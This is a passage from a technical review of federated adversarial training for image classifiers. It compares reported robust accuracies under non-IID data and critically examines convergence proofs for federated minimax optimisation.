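A larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues, also from 2023, used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. They reported robust accuracy as the mean over four attacks. On CIFAR-10, plain FAT reached 57.99% natural and 31.95% robust accuracy with IID data, and 46.84% and 26.79% with non-IID data. They then replaced FedAvg with FedProx, FedNova and Scaffold, three algorithms designed for clients whose data differ. Non-IID robust accuracy stayed between 26.5% and 27.5%, and Scaffold reduced natural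 accuracy to 42.44%. But in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Scaffold raised AutoAttack accuracy on skewed CIFAR-100 from 12.23% to 15.29%, though it failed to converge on CelebA.

More recent papers add less than you might expect. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, from December 2025, the global model reached 10.97% natural accuracy, about the rate of random guessing, when each client held a single CIFAR-10 class. The paper's robust accuracies are hard to trust. With ten IID clients, it reports 77% accuracy under PGD but only 66.23% on natural images. In a sound evaluation, accuracy under attack can't exceed natural accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The Gaussian noise added to the test images may partly explain the discrepancy. The paper also gives two different natural accuracies, 26.67%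 and 57.82%, for clients with two classes each.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (August 2026) uses plain FAT as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with both IID and non-IID clients. Its attacks come from other models, so they are not comparable with PGD on the model's own weights. Against undefended models, these attacks tended to be slightly weaker when the data was non-IID, which the paper attributes to the attacker's and victim's data differing more. Such a test could therefore understate the damage from skew. In *RobQFL* (2025), which trains quantum classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, splitting the data by label removed about half of the models' robustness on the paper's own aggregate measure.

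### Why these scores cannot be ranked

Reported accuracy can differ even within one paper. Zhang and colleagues report 46.84% natural accuracy for plain FAT on non-IID CIFAR-10 in one comparison and 15.27% in another. Their two IID figures, 57.99% and 58.75%, are close, so the most likely reason is that the two comparisons split the non-IID data differently.

Reported accuracy varies between papers even when the network and the split are the same. Shah and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both trained NIN on five clients with the 2% skew and ε = 8. With one local epoch per round, the first group reported 67% natural and 36% robust accuracy, and the second 57.61% and 33.18%. Most of the gap in natural accuracy is unrelated to federation, since their centrally trained models already differ by 8.5 points. The two groups also used different attacks, one with ten PGD steps and the other with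 twenty.

The drop in accuracy from IID to non-IID data is easier to compare across papers than raw scores. Relative to each paper's own IID run, NIN lost six points of robust accuracy on skewed data in a 2021 paper and 4.9 points under PGD-20 in a 2023 paper. The drop still depends on how the data is split among clients, and it means little if the IID and non-IID models are not both taken from their best round or both from their last.

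### The part that label skew explains

Skewed data lowers FedAvg's accuracy even without adversarial training, but adversarial training can make the loss larger. Shah and colleagues wrote that both natural and robust accuracy drop much more under adversarial training, though their table supports this for natural accuracy on only one of three networks. Moving from IID to skewed data lowered natural accuracy by 8.5 points with ordinary training and 7.5 with adversarial training on NIN, by 4 and 6.5 on VGG-9, and by 4 and 0 on EMNIST. Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer effect on CIFAR-10, where the same change lowered accuracy by 17.7 points with ordinary training and 43.5 with plain FAT.

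Robust accuracy has no such baseline, because ordinary models score close to zero under attack with any split. A rough substitute is to assume that skew lowers robust accuracy in the same proportion as natural accuracy. This would happen if skew made the model worse at classifying in general, without making its correct answers easier for an attack to change. The table applies this assumption to the nine comparisons that report both accuracies for IID and skewed clients. Shah and colleagues measure robust accuracy under PGD, and the other comparisons use AutoAttack.

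| Source | Dataset | Robust, IID (%) | Skewed, if proportional (%) | Skewed, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | CIFAR-10, NIN | 42 | 37.8 | 36 |
| Shah and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 44 | 40.2 | 36 |
| Shah and colleagues | EMNIST | 72 | 72 | 58 |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 34.0 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | SVHN | 70.1 | 68.4 | 66.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
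| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST | 50.4 | 50.1 | 43.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 60.9 | 58.4 | 49.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 22.1 | 5.7 | 8.6 |

In seven of the nine cases, robust accuracy fell further than the proportional rule predicts. The excess is largest on handwritten characters and clothing, where natural accuracy barely changed. Skew therefore seems to harm robustness beyond its effect on natural accuracy. Both exceptions are on CIFAR-10, where the loss of natural accuracy is enough to explain all of the loss of robust accuracy. One of them is the setting in which Zhu and colleagues developed their theory that adversarial training makes skew worse.

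Reducing the skew recovers much of the accuracy. When *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* gave every one-class client some shared images of all ten classes, natural accuracy rose from 10.97% to 67.42%. This confirms that skew is a cause of the loss, but it doesn't show how skew lowers accuracy, because more balanced data would also make the clients' attacks more alike and give each client more examples of its rare classes.

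### Do the clients' attacks push their models apart?

Shah and colleagues proposed in 2021 that adversarial training makes clients' data differ more from one another, and Zhu and colleagues developed the idea as "exacerbated heterogeneity". In Zhu's account, a client with skewed data has a model biased towards its own classes. The adversarial examples generated from that model have the same bias, and training on them increases it. If this is right, stronger attacks should make the clients' data differ even more.

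Shah and colleagues found the first evidence by comparing what the clients' networks had learned. They used SVCCA, which records how each neuron in a layer responds to a set of inputs and measures how much the spaces spanned by two layers' responses overlap. A score of 1 means the two layers carry the same information, even if individual neurons differ, and lower scores mean more drift. With skewed data and 50 local epochs per round, scores were generally lower after adversarial training than after ordinary training, especially in layers near the output. However, the comparison covers only two of the five clients and one network, NIN, trained for far more local epochs per round than gave the best accuracy.

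Zhu and colleagues used a simpler measure, the distance between each client's weights and the average, $\|\theta_k - \bar\theta\|_2$. For plain FAT on skewed CIFAR-10 this distance doubled during training, from 11.56 at round 10 to 23.49 at round 100, and robust accuracy fell in the later part of that period. On SVHN, they raised ε from 1 to 4 and saw the distance grow with it. The late loss of robustness grew with ε too:

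| Best minus last robust accuracy, in points | Smallest ε | Middle ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 2, 4, 8) | 6.33 | 11.16 | 13.06 |
| SVHN (ε = 1, 2, 4) | 4.65 | 5.63 | 6.43 |

These trends fit the hypothesis, but distance is a poor measure of disagreement because it depends on how far the clients move as well as on whether they move in different directions. A stronger attack raises the loss and can lengthen the gradients, so even IID clients could end each round further apart because each takes larger steps along its own noisy path. The experiment lacks a control that measures the same distances between IID clients. If those distances grow just as fast with ε, the growth can't be attributed to skew.

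Distance also predicts accuracy poorly. FedProx, which penalizes each client's model for moving away from the server's, cut the distance at round 100 from 23.49 to 12.61. PGD-20 accuracy rose by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, from 32.56% to 33.83%, and fell by half a point on SVHN. It should have improved much more if drift were the main cause of the loss. Zhu and colleagues' method, which weights the clients differently at the server, reduced the distance by only 7% but gained 4.6 points on CIFAR-10. They reply that accuracy depends on how much the drift increases over training. But drift increased less with FedProx (by 7.9) than with their method (by 9.7), and their method was still more accurate.

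Training for robustness need not make client models diverge. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network in stages with a regularisation term based on strong convexity, and shows theoretically that strong robustness in this setting implies low inconsistency between the local and global models. This result doesn't carry over to plain FAT, which has no such term.

A direct test would change only the model that the clients attack. In one run, the clients would compute their perturbations on their own models, and in the other, on the server's model. The test would adjust the radius so that both attacks raise the loss by the same amount. If attacking local models makes the clients' models diverge, the second run should lose less accuracy when the data are skewed.

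### What a bound on the gradients can prove

Ding, An and colleagues, in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2025, offer a mathematical argument for exacerbated heterogeneity. They bound the difference between one client's gradient and the global gradient at the same weights:

$$\|\nabla\rho_k(\theta) - \nabla\rho(\theta)\| \;\le\; (2\varepsilon L_z + 6L)\,D_k$$

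- $\rho_k$ is client k's robust loss, averaged here over the distribution its data comes from, and $\rho$ is the average over all clients.
- $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius.
- $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change, so no single example has a gradient longer than $L$.
- $L_z$ limits how fast an example's gradient can change as the example itself changes.
- $D_k$ is the largest of three distances: between the client's clean and perturbed data, between the client's clean data and the global clean data, and between the global clean and perturbed data.

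The distances are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They range from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

The right-hand side grows with ε, both directly and through $D_k$. Ding and colleagues conclude from this that stronger attacks make the clients more heterogeneous. That doesn't follow, because an upper bound can grow while the quantity it bounds stays the same or shrinks.

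If every client draws its data from the same distribution (the IID case), every client has the same robust loss, so the difference between their gradients is zero at any ε. The bound is still positive and grows with ε, because $D_k$ includes the distance between clean and perturbed data, which is unrelated to differences between clients.

The bound is also often too loose to be informative. Each example's gradient has norm at most $L$, so two averages of such gradients differ by at most $2L$, whatever the data or attack. The lemma's bound exceeds $2L$ as soon as $D_k$ reaches one third. This can happen even at a tiny ε, because total variation doesn't depend on how far the examples move. If an attack shifts every image in a finite dataset slightly, so that none matches an original, the clean and perturbed sets don't overlap and the distance between them is 1. The lemma's bound is then at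 least $6L$, three times the largest possible difference.

In the two-client example from the previous section, raising ε from 0 to 0.5 can increase or decrease the true difference between each client's gradient and the average. The difference grows from 1.88 to 3.00 at w = 1.25 but shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 at w = 0.3.

The paper's experiments don't show whether clients' robust gradients differ more as ε grows, because they measure the gap between training and test accuracy, not the difference between gradients. On SVHN with 40 clients, that gap widened as ε grew. Ding and colleagues interpret this as greater heterogeneity, but ordinary overfitting to adversarial examples would also widen the gap. Measuring the gradients directly would be straightforward. One could compute each client's robust gradient at the same weights for several values of ε and compare the directions.

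### Too many local epochs

Averaging less often reduces communication, but Shah and colleagues found that the early gains from doing so with adversarial training don't last. On skewed data, runs with more local epochs between averaging rounds (larger E) improved much faster at first and almost reached the accuracy of E = 1, but their robust accuracy then dropped significantly as training continued. The SVCCA scores were also much lower with 50 local epochs than with 20.

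After 50 rounds, more local epochs meant lower robust accuracy on every network they tested:

| Robust accuracy after 50 rounds (%) | Fewer local epochs | More local epochs |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 5 clients (E = 5 and 20) | 53.3 | 47.0 |
| EMNIST, 10 clients (E = 5 and 20) | 48.4 | 42.5 |
| NIN, 5 clients (E = 20 and 50) | 27.8 | 24.5 |
| NIN, 10 clients (E = 20 and 50) | 25.4 | 21.7 |
| VGG-9, 5 clients (E = 20 and 50) | 31.3 | 30.6 |
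| VGG-9, 10 clients (E = 20 and 50) | 29.0 | 28.5 |

Because these comparisons fix the number of rounds, a larger E both makes averaging less frequent per epoch and increases the total amount of training. Fifty rounds of 50 epochs take every client through its data 2,500 times, which leaves plenty of opportunity to overfit.

One pair of runs comes close to separating the effect of infrequent averaging from that of overfitting through too many passes over the data. NIN with five clients and E = 1 converged after about 800 rounds, or 800 passes, with 67% natural and 36% robust accuracy. With E = 20, it made 1,000 passes in 50 rounds and reached 67.1% natural and 27.8% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was about eight points lower, although natural accuracy was almost identical and the amount of training was similar. This is probably the best evidence that infrequent averaging harms robustness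 in particular and that overfitting isn't the whole explanation. However, both runs used the same network and the same split of skewed data, so they don't show whether IID clients would lose robustness in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller effect on the same network and split. Reducing E from 10 to 1 raised PGD-20 accuracy from 32.58% to 33.18%, and robust accuracy still fell late in training with one, five or ten local epochs. They take this as a sign that local epochs are not the root of the problem. But too little training could have hidden most of the benefit of frequent averaging. If they kept to their standard schedule of 100 rounds, the model trained for 100 local epochs at E = 1 instead of 1,000 at E = 10. Shah and colleagues needed 800 rounds to converge at E = 1.

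Very small values of E can also slow convergence. Zhang and colleagues found that their improved version of FAT converged slowly at both E = 2 and E = 20, and they settled on E = 5.

### Robust overfitting

Even without federation, adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting, in which a model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while its robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this in centrally trained networks in 2020. The late drop in plain FAT looks very similar. Like the other explanation, robust overfitting predicts a larger drop under stronger attacks, because they are harder to fit in a way that carries over to new images.

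Federated clients seem especially prone to overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhu and colleagues, each of the five clients holds about 10,000 images instead of the full 50,000 and goes over them 1,000 times. With the 2% skew, each client has 100 images of each minority class, few enough to memorise.

Results on SVHN are direct evidence that clients overfit. Zhu and colleagues held out part of each client's data as a local test set. Robust accuracy was 12.7 to 21.6 points higher on the training part than on the test part, with an average gap of 16.7 points. Both parts have the same mix of classes, so label skew between clients can't account for the gap. The gap shows that much of the clients' robustness was limited to images they had trained on, though it doesn't prove that robustness declined over time.

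Overfitting to small datasets isn't enough to explain the accuracy lost to skew. IID clients hold as many images as skewed clients and train for as long, yet on CIFAR-10 their federated model came within about half a point of the central model's accuracy under AutoAttack. Overfitting could still interact with skew, for instance by being worst on each client's rare classes.

Differences between clients' data don't explain all of the loss of robustness. Zhu and colleagues designed a server weighting to counter the heterogeneity that adversarial training exacerbates. It raised PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.6 points with skewed clients, but by 5.4 points with IID clients. If it worked mainly by correcting for differences in the clients' data, it should have helped more where the data differed. They suggest that IID clients may each overfit in a different direction, so their models diverge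 even though their data doesn't. That is a reasonable guess, but it makes overfitting a cause of drift, which is hard to distinguish from drift causing the loss of robustness.

Zhu and colleagues' plot of central training shows no comparable late drop. This would be evidence against overfitting if the central model had made as many passes over the data as the clients did. A fair comparison would run central, IID and skewed training for the same 1,000 passes and record robust accuracy on training and test images after every round. A late drop of about 13 points in all three would suggest robust overfitting, while a drop only with skewed clients would suggest that the differences between them are the cause.

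## At what rate does minimax theory say the procedure converges?

If every client's robust loss were smooth and strongly convex, plain FAT would come within order 1/T of the lowest global robust loss after T rounds, as long as the clients keep reducing their step size. A neural network's robust loss is neither smooth nor strongly convex. For such losses, researchers can usually prove only that training approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, and reaching one within a target error ν can take on the order of 1/ν⁸ gradient computations. Most of these proofs also assume an attacker quite unlike PGD.

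### Smooth, strongly convex losses

A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance that the weights move. It is μ-strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. (L is now this constant, not the loss itself.)

Zhu and colleagues prove a convergence bound for their own method, in which the server weights clients by their adversarial loss. With the weighting switched off, the method is plain FAT, and the bound becomes one that Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, had proved for ordinary FedAvg. If all clients take part and each makes E steps per round, then

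$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(\theta^T)]-\rho^* \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{\gamma+ET-1}\left(\frac{2B}{\mu}+\frac{\mu\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta^0-\theta^*\|^2\right)$$

$$B=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{N_k}{N}\Big)^2\sigma_k^2+6L\Gamma+8(E-1)^2\varsigma^2$$

- $\rho^*$ is the lowest possible global robust loss, and $\theta^*$ the weights that reach it.
- $\kappa = L/\mu$, and $\gamma$ is the larger of $8\kappa$ and E.
- $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of client k's gradient from one random batch to another.
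- $\varsigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of any client's batch gradient.
- $\Gamma = \rho^* - \sum_k (N_k/N)\rho_k^*$ measures heterogeneity, where $\rho_k^*$ is the lowest robust loss that client k could reach alone.

Li and colleagues count gradient steps, so their T appears here as ET. For fixed E, the right-hand side shrinks as 1/T.

The term Γ is the average increase in clients' loss from sharing one model. In the earlier example with one weight and two clients, an attack with ε = 0.5 raises Γ from 0.45 to 0.51, whereas the gradient measure ζ⋆ falls. This is an increase of only 14%, while the excess loss from averaging more than triples.

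The last term of B comes from local models drifting. Its factor 8(E − 1)² is 0 for one local step, 128 for five and 648 for ten. E is the number of steps, not epochs, so a client that goes once through 10,000 images in batches of 100 has E = 100 and a factor of 78,408.

A larger E also fits more steps into each round. After a given number of rounds, the drift part of the error grows roughly in proportion to E, while the noise and heterogeneity parts shrink as 1/E. Li and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds needed first falls and then rises with E, so an intermediate value is best. The bound also requires E to grow more slowly than the square root of the total number of steps. These results don't give a usable number for a real network, because nobody knows the constants.

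At E = 1 the drift term disappears but 6LΓ remains. The remaining term must be slack in the proof, because how the data is divided among clients makes no difference on average when they take one step per round.

### Why the step size has to shrink

The bound assumes a step size of 2/(μ(γ + t)) at local step t. Li and colleagues show that the step size must decay. They construct a regularised linear regression in which FedAvg with a fixed step size η and E > 1 ends up at least order η(E − 1) away from the optimum, even when clients compute gradients on all their data.

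The two-client example without an attack behaves the same way. With five local steps per round and η = 0.1, the model settles at 0.96, 0.16 above the optimum of 0.80. With η = 0.01, it settles at about 0.815, a gap of 0.015, so cutting the step size by a factor of ten cuts the gap by about the same factor. A step size that decays as 1/t eventually removes the gap, and because the sum of 1/t is infinite, the model can still reach the optimum however far away it starts.

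Even in the convex setting, the theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy. The gradient of a strongly convex function grows without limit as the weights move away from the minimum, so a finite ς² is possible only if the weights stay in a bounded region. Zhu and colleagues took the assumptions from Li and colleagues and note that later work could relax some of them. The radius ε and the number of PGD steps do not appear in the bound, so a stronger attack can change it only through the constants, and the theorem does not show how.

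### Kinks in the robust loss

The proof also needs each client's robust loss to be smooth, which does not follow from the loss being smooth at every fixed input. In the one-weight example with x = 1, y = 2 and ε = 0.5, the loss at each fixed input is a parabola in w. But the worst input is 0.5 when w is just below 2 and 1.5 when w is just above 2, so the slope of the robust loss jumps from −0.5 to 1.5 at w = 2.

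Linear classifiers with many inputs have the same problem. The worst perturbation moves each pixel by the full ε, in a direction that depends on the sign of that pixel's weight. When the weight passes through zero, the worst shift for that pixel jumps from one end of its range to the other. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* cites such jumps as the reason the robust loss has kinks even when the attacker's problem is concave. Danskin's theorem provides a gradient only where a single perturbation is worst.

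A neural network's loss is also nonconvex in its weights, so these methods are not guaranteed to reach the lowest loss. Proofs usually show instead that the gradient becomes small, but this test also fails at a kink. In the example above, a model can be arbitrarily close to the minimum at w = 2 and still have a slope of at least 0.5 in size.

The standard repair is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of the loss:

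$$M(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\Big\{\rho(\theta')+L\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\Big\}$$

For each θ, the envelope M(θ) is the minimum over all weights of the robust loss ρ plus a penalty for distance from θ. If the loss is L-smooth in the weights at every fixed perturbation, the penalty curves upward more than ρ can curve downward, so the minimum is at a single point $\hat\theta$. M is then differentiable everywhere, with gradient $2L(\theta-\hat\theta)$.

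In the example, L = 2.25, the largest curvature that any permitted input gives. At w = 2.01 the robust loss has a slope of 1.52, which would suggest that the model is far from converged. The nearby minimiser is $\hat w = 2$, so the envelope's slope is $2L(w - \hat w) = 4.5 \times 0.01 = 0.045$, and this slope goes to zero as w approaches 2.

If the envelope's gradient has size ν, some model within a distance of ν/(2L) is nearly stationary for the robust loss. This guarantee is weak because the nearby model could be a saddle point or a poor local minimum, and the result does not bound its robust loss. ReLU networks also violate the assumption that the loss is smooth at fixed inputs.

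The kinks disappear if the attacker's problem is strongly concave, because the worst perturbation is then unique and moves continuously with the weights. One way to ensure this is to replace the hard limit ε with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, heavy enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss in the input. Zhu and colleagues do this in a second theorem, for centralised training. The average squared gradient falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, but only down to a floor of $4L_{\theta x}^2 a/\lambda$. Here a is the amount by which the attack falls short of the true maximum, λ is the strength of the concavity, and $L_{\theta x}$ bounds how fast the gradient for the weights changes with the input. A better attack lowers this floor, but more training does not.

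### What earlier analyses maximise over

Most federated minimax theory studies the problem

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(\theta,\delta)$$

with one variable δ for everybody. FAT instead has the maximum inside the sum, with separate perturbations for each client and each image. Convergence on the first problem does not imply convergence on the second.

*Local Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent* (Deng and Mahdavi, 2021) extended FedAvg to the shared version. In its algorithm, Local SGDA, each client repeatedly takes one descent step on its copy of θ and one ascent step on its copy of δ. The server then averages the clients' copies of θ and δ. Adversarially robust learning is one of the paper's motivating applications, but its example, a robust linear regression, adds the same δ to every data point, which weakens the attacker.

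As in FedAvg, local steps create an error that a fixed step size cannot remove. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022) proves that Local SGDA with fixed step sizes generally does not converge to the optimum, even with exact gradients.

Sharma, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Minimax Optimization*, improved the rates for Local SGDA and a variant of it. They split the error into a part that remains if the clients average after every step and a part due to local steps. When f satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition in δ (explained below), the second part is of order

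$$\kappa^2(E-1)^2\Big[\eta_\delta^2(\sigma^2+\zeta_\delta^2)+\eta_\theta^2\zeta_\theta^2\Big]$$

where $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\delta$ are the two step sizes, σ² is the gradient noise, and $\zeta_\theta$ and $\zeta_\delta$ limit how much the clients' gradients differ. The factor (E − 1)² is the same as in the strongly convex bound. Here heterogeneity also drops out at E = 1, as it should.

Sharma and colleagues also ran what they call robust neural network training, with 20 clients and skewed CIFAR-10 data. The attacker again had to use the same perturbation for every image. Taking more local steps between averagings reduced communication in that test, but this is little evidence about FAT, where Shah and colleagues found that infrequent averaging reduced robustness to PGD.

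In *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2021), the attacker chooses the weight on each client's loss instead of perturbing the inputs, and the server stores these weights. Since the total loss is linear in the weights, the worst case puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. The resulting model should serve every client reasonably well, which is a form of fairness but doesn't protect against perturbed images. The server can update the weights only once per round, which slows convergence. The method partly compensates by having clients report their models from one randomly chosen local step, from which the server estimates the weight updates it missed.

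*Robust Federated Learning* (Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues, 2020) is the closest early analysis to FAT. Each client k has an attacker who applies one transformation $x \to \Lambda_k x + \delta_k$ to all of that client's images. The transformation is meant to model differences between cameras, such as brightness and contrast. A penalty keeps it close to the identity, and clients never send it to the server. To save computation, each client takes one ascent step on the transformation per local step instead of solving the inner problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove convergence for losses that satisfy Polyak-Łojasiewicz conditions. Their trained classifiers also did better than FedAvg under FGSM and PGD attacks, although the theory covers only one distortion per client.

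The table lists the complexity bounds that these papers prove for nonconvex losses, ignoring constants. The target ν is the size of the gradient, measured on the Moreau envelope in the concave and linear cases. "PL" stands for the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition in the attacker's variable.

| Analysis | Attacker's variable | Where it is kept | Gradient computations per client | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
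| Deng and Mahdavi, PL | One δ for all data | Clients, then averaged | 1/ν⁶ | 1/ν⁴ |
| Deng and colleagues, linear | Weights on clients | Server | 1/ν¹⁶ | 1/ν¹² |
| Sharma and colleagues, concave | One δ for all data | Clients, then averaged | 1/ν⁸ | 1/ν⁷ |
| Sharma and colleagues, PL | One δ for all data | Clients, then averaged | 1/ν⁴ | 1/ν³ |
| *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization*, concave | One variable per client | Clients only | 1/ν⁸ | 1/ν⁴ |
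| Same paper, PL with variance reduction | One variable per client | Clients only | 1/ν⁴ | 1/ν³ |

Several papers have improved on the shared-variable results. *SAGDA* (2022) needs only about 1/ν² rounds and lists federated adversarial training among its applications. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Minimax Optimization in Federated Learning* (2023) lowers the complexity for several classes of nonconvex problem. Zhang (2025), in *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises*, does not assume that gradient noise has finite variance, an assumption that may be unrealistic for deep networks. If the noise has finite moments only up to order s, with s between 1 and 2, the gradient shrinks as N^(−(s − 1)/(2s)), where N is the total number of gradient computations. For s = 2 this rate is N^(−1/4), or 1/ν⁴ computations, and convergence slows as s falls.

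### Perturbations kept at the clients

*Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization*, from October 2026, analyses a problem with the same structure as FAT:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{\delta_k\in S_k} f_k(\theta,\delta_k)$$

The set $S_k$ can be any closed, bounded, convex set, such as all perturbations of client k's images within radius ε. At every local step, client k moves its weights down the gradient and δ_k up the gradient, then projects δ_k back into $S_k$. The server averages the weights, while δ_k stays on the client and carries over into the next round.

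Because each client keeps its own δ_k, a proof no longer has to bound how far the clients' copies of δ move apart, as earlier analyses did. It does have to account for the worst perturbation changing with the client's current weights. The analysis therefore uses a larger step size for δ_k than for the weights, so that δ_k can track these changes.

If f_k is concave in δ_k, reducing the gradient of the Moreau envelope to size ν takes on the order of 1/ν⁸ gradient computations and 1/ν⁴ rounds. Halving ν multiplies the computations by 256 and the rounds by 16. The number of gradient computations matches the known rate for the same kind of algorithm on a single machine. The step sizes must be of order ν² for the perturbation and ν⁶ for the weights, and clients take about 1/ν⁴ steps between averagings. For ν = 0.1, that would mean 10,000 local steps in each of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

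Adding clients helps less here than in the shared-variable analyses. Averaging K models reduces the noise in the weights' gradients but not the noise in each client's perturbation. Therefore, unlike Sharma and colleagues' bound for the concave case, this bound does not fall in proportion to K.

One term in the bound is proportional to $D^2/(E\eta_\delta)$, where D is the diameter of the largest set $S_k$. At E = 1 this term is at least 16L²D² no matter how long training lasts, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for clients that average after every step. This is very likely a weakness of the proof, because clients cannot drift apart at E = 1. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that long gaps between averagings are good for robustness.

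### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and the noise floor

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition can replace concavity. For an attacker without constraints, it requires a constant μ > 0 such that

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\delta f(\theta,\delta)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\Big(\max_{\delta'}f(\theta,\delta')-f(\theta,\delta)\Big)$$

for every δ. If the loss is still well below its maximum, the gradient has to be large. The function may curve in either direction, but it cannot have a flat spot anywhere except at a global maximum, so gradient ascent can't get stuck.

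With a limit on the perturbation, this is not enough. At the edge of $S_k$ the gradient may be large but point outwards, and the projection then undoes the whole step. The paper therefore replaces the gradient with the gradient mapping,

$$G(\theta,\delta)=\frac{1}{s}\Big(\Pi_{S_k}\big(\delta+s\nabla_\delta f(\theta,\delta)\big)-\delta\Big)$$

which is the distance and direction that δ actually moves in a projected step of size s, divided by s. Under this version of the condition the robust loss is smooth, and no envelope is necessary.

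But for the plain algorithm, the paper doesn't prove that the gradient goes to zero. After n local steps, its bound on the average squared gradient has one term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and another that stays at $96L^2\sigma_\delta^2/\mu^2$, where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the noise in the perturbation's gradient. Neither smaller steps nor more clients reduce the second term. The paper attributes this constant term to the perturbations never leaving the clients, so the server can't average out their noise.

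There are good reasons to doubt that the floor is a property of the algorithm. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so its constant term doesn't prove that the error stays that high. The lack of averaging can't fully explain the floor either, because the bound of Sharma and colleagues also holds for a single client, where there is nothing to average, and its noise term still shrinks with the step size. Their attacker is unconstrained, so projection could still be the cause, but it creates no such floor when f is strongly concave in δ, which is a special case of the PL condition. With the weights fixed, a noisy projected step of size η on average multiplies the squared distance to the worst perturbation by at most 1 − ημ and adds at most $\eta^2\sigma_\delta^2$. The squared distance therefore settles at or below about $\eta\sigma_\delta^2/\mu$, which goes to zero with η.

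The paper's remedy is variance reduction. At the start of each round, client k stores its weights $\bar\theta$ and perturbation $\bar\delta_k$, and computes the exact gradient $\bar g_k$ for the perturbation at that point from all of its data. At each later step, with a random batch b, it moves the perturbation in the direction

$$v=\nabla_\delta f_k(\theta_k,\delta_k;b)-\nabla_\delta f_k(\bar\theta,\bar\delta_k;b)+\bar g_k$$

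Both batch gradients use the same batch, so an unusual batch shifts them in nearly the same way and the shift cancels in their difference. What remains depends on how far the client has moved since the start of the round, which shrinks with the step sizes. This change removes the floor from the bound. The procedure then needs on the order of 1/ν⁴ gradient computations and 1/ν³ rounds, the same powers of ν that Sharma and colleagues obtained with a shared variable. The client must compute a second batch gradient at every step and make a full pass over its data in every round, but its messages to the server stay the same size.

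A synthetic test compares the two algorithms using ten clients, five weights and three perturbation coordinates. The plain algorithm levelled off, while the variance-reduced one reached a squared gradient roughly a hundred times lower. This shows that variance reduction can help a lot at given step sizes. The test is weaker evidence for a floor that no step size can remove, because the reported comparison varies the noise level but not the step size.

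The test function is also easier than it looks. It is nonconcave overall, but the perturbations stay between −0.25 and 0.25, and the paper's check of the PL condition applies when the unconstrained maximum lies inside that range. The perturbation is then always within 0.5 of the maximum, and the function is strongly concave in that region. By the argument above, the plain algorithm's tracking error should shrink with the step size in this case.

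### The paper's experiments with real data

In the language-model experiment described earlier, separate noise generators raised the worst client's accuracy on clean text but slightly lowered the mean. Ordinary training without an adversary scored 34.1% for the worst client and 55.6% on average, almost exactly the same as the shared generator. Because the test text was clean, the gain from separate generators concerns fairness between clients and is not evidence of adversarial robustness.

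A second experiment fits the theory better. Clients learned to tell low digits from high ones in a version of MNIST where colour predicted the answer for 80% of the training images but was useless at test time. Each client's attacker could shift weight between four groups of images, one for each combination of colour and class. The loss is linear in these weights, so the concavity assumption holds exactly. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.2% with ordinary training, 52.2% with one set of weights for all clients, and 72.4% with separate weights for each client. The local attackers clearly helped against a shift in the mix of images, but the experiment did not involve perturbed pixels.

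### How PGD differs from the attackers in the theorems

The proofs rely on the attacker keeping its variable from one step to the next. Because the weights move slowly, the perturbation gets closer to the worst case as training goes on. PGD instead starts again for every batch and takes a fixed number of steps. After seven steps it may fall short of the maximum, and this shortfall need not shrink as T grows. The second theorem of Zhu and colleagues describes this situation better because its bound has a floor proportional to the shortfall, but it covers only centralised training in which the attacker's objective is strongly concave.

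Clients could store perturbations between rounds, but this would be awkward. A client with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would have to store 30.7 million numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. It would also update each image's perturbation only once per epoch, by which time the weights have changed a lot.

PGD avoids the noise that variance reduction is designed to remove. With the weights fixed, the gradient for one image's perturbation depends on that image alone, so there is no sampling noise unless the network has random layers or mixes images within a batch. The supposed noise floor applies when the attacker's variable affects many examples at once, as with a noise generator or a set of group weights.

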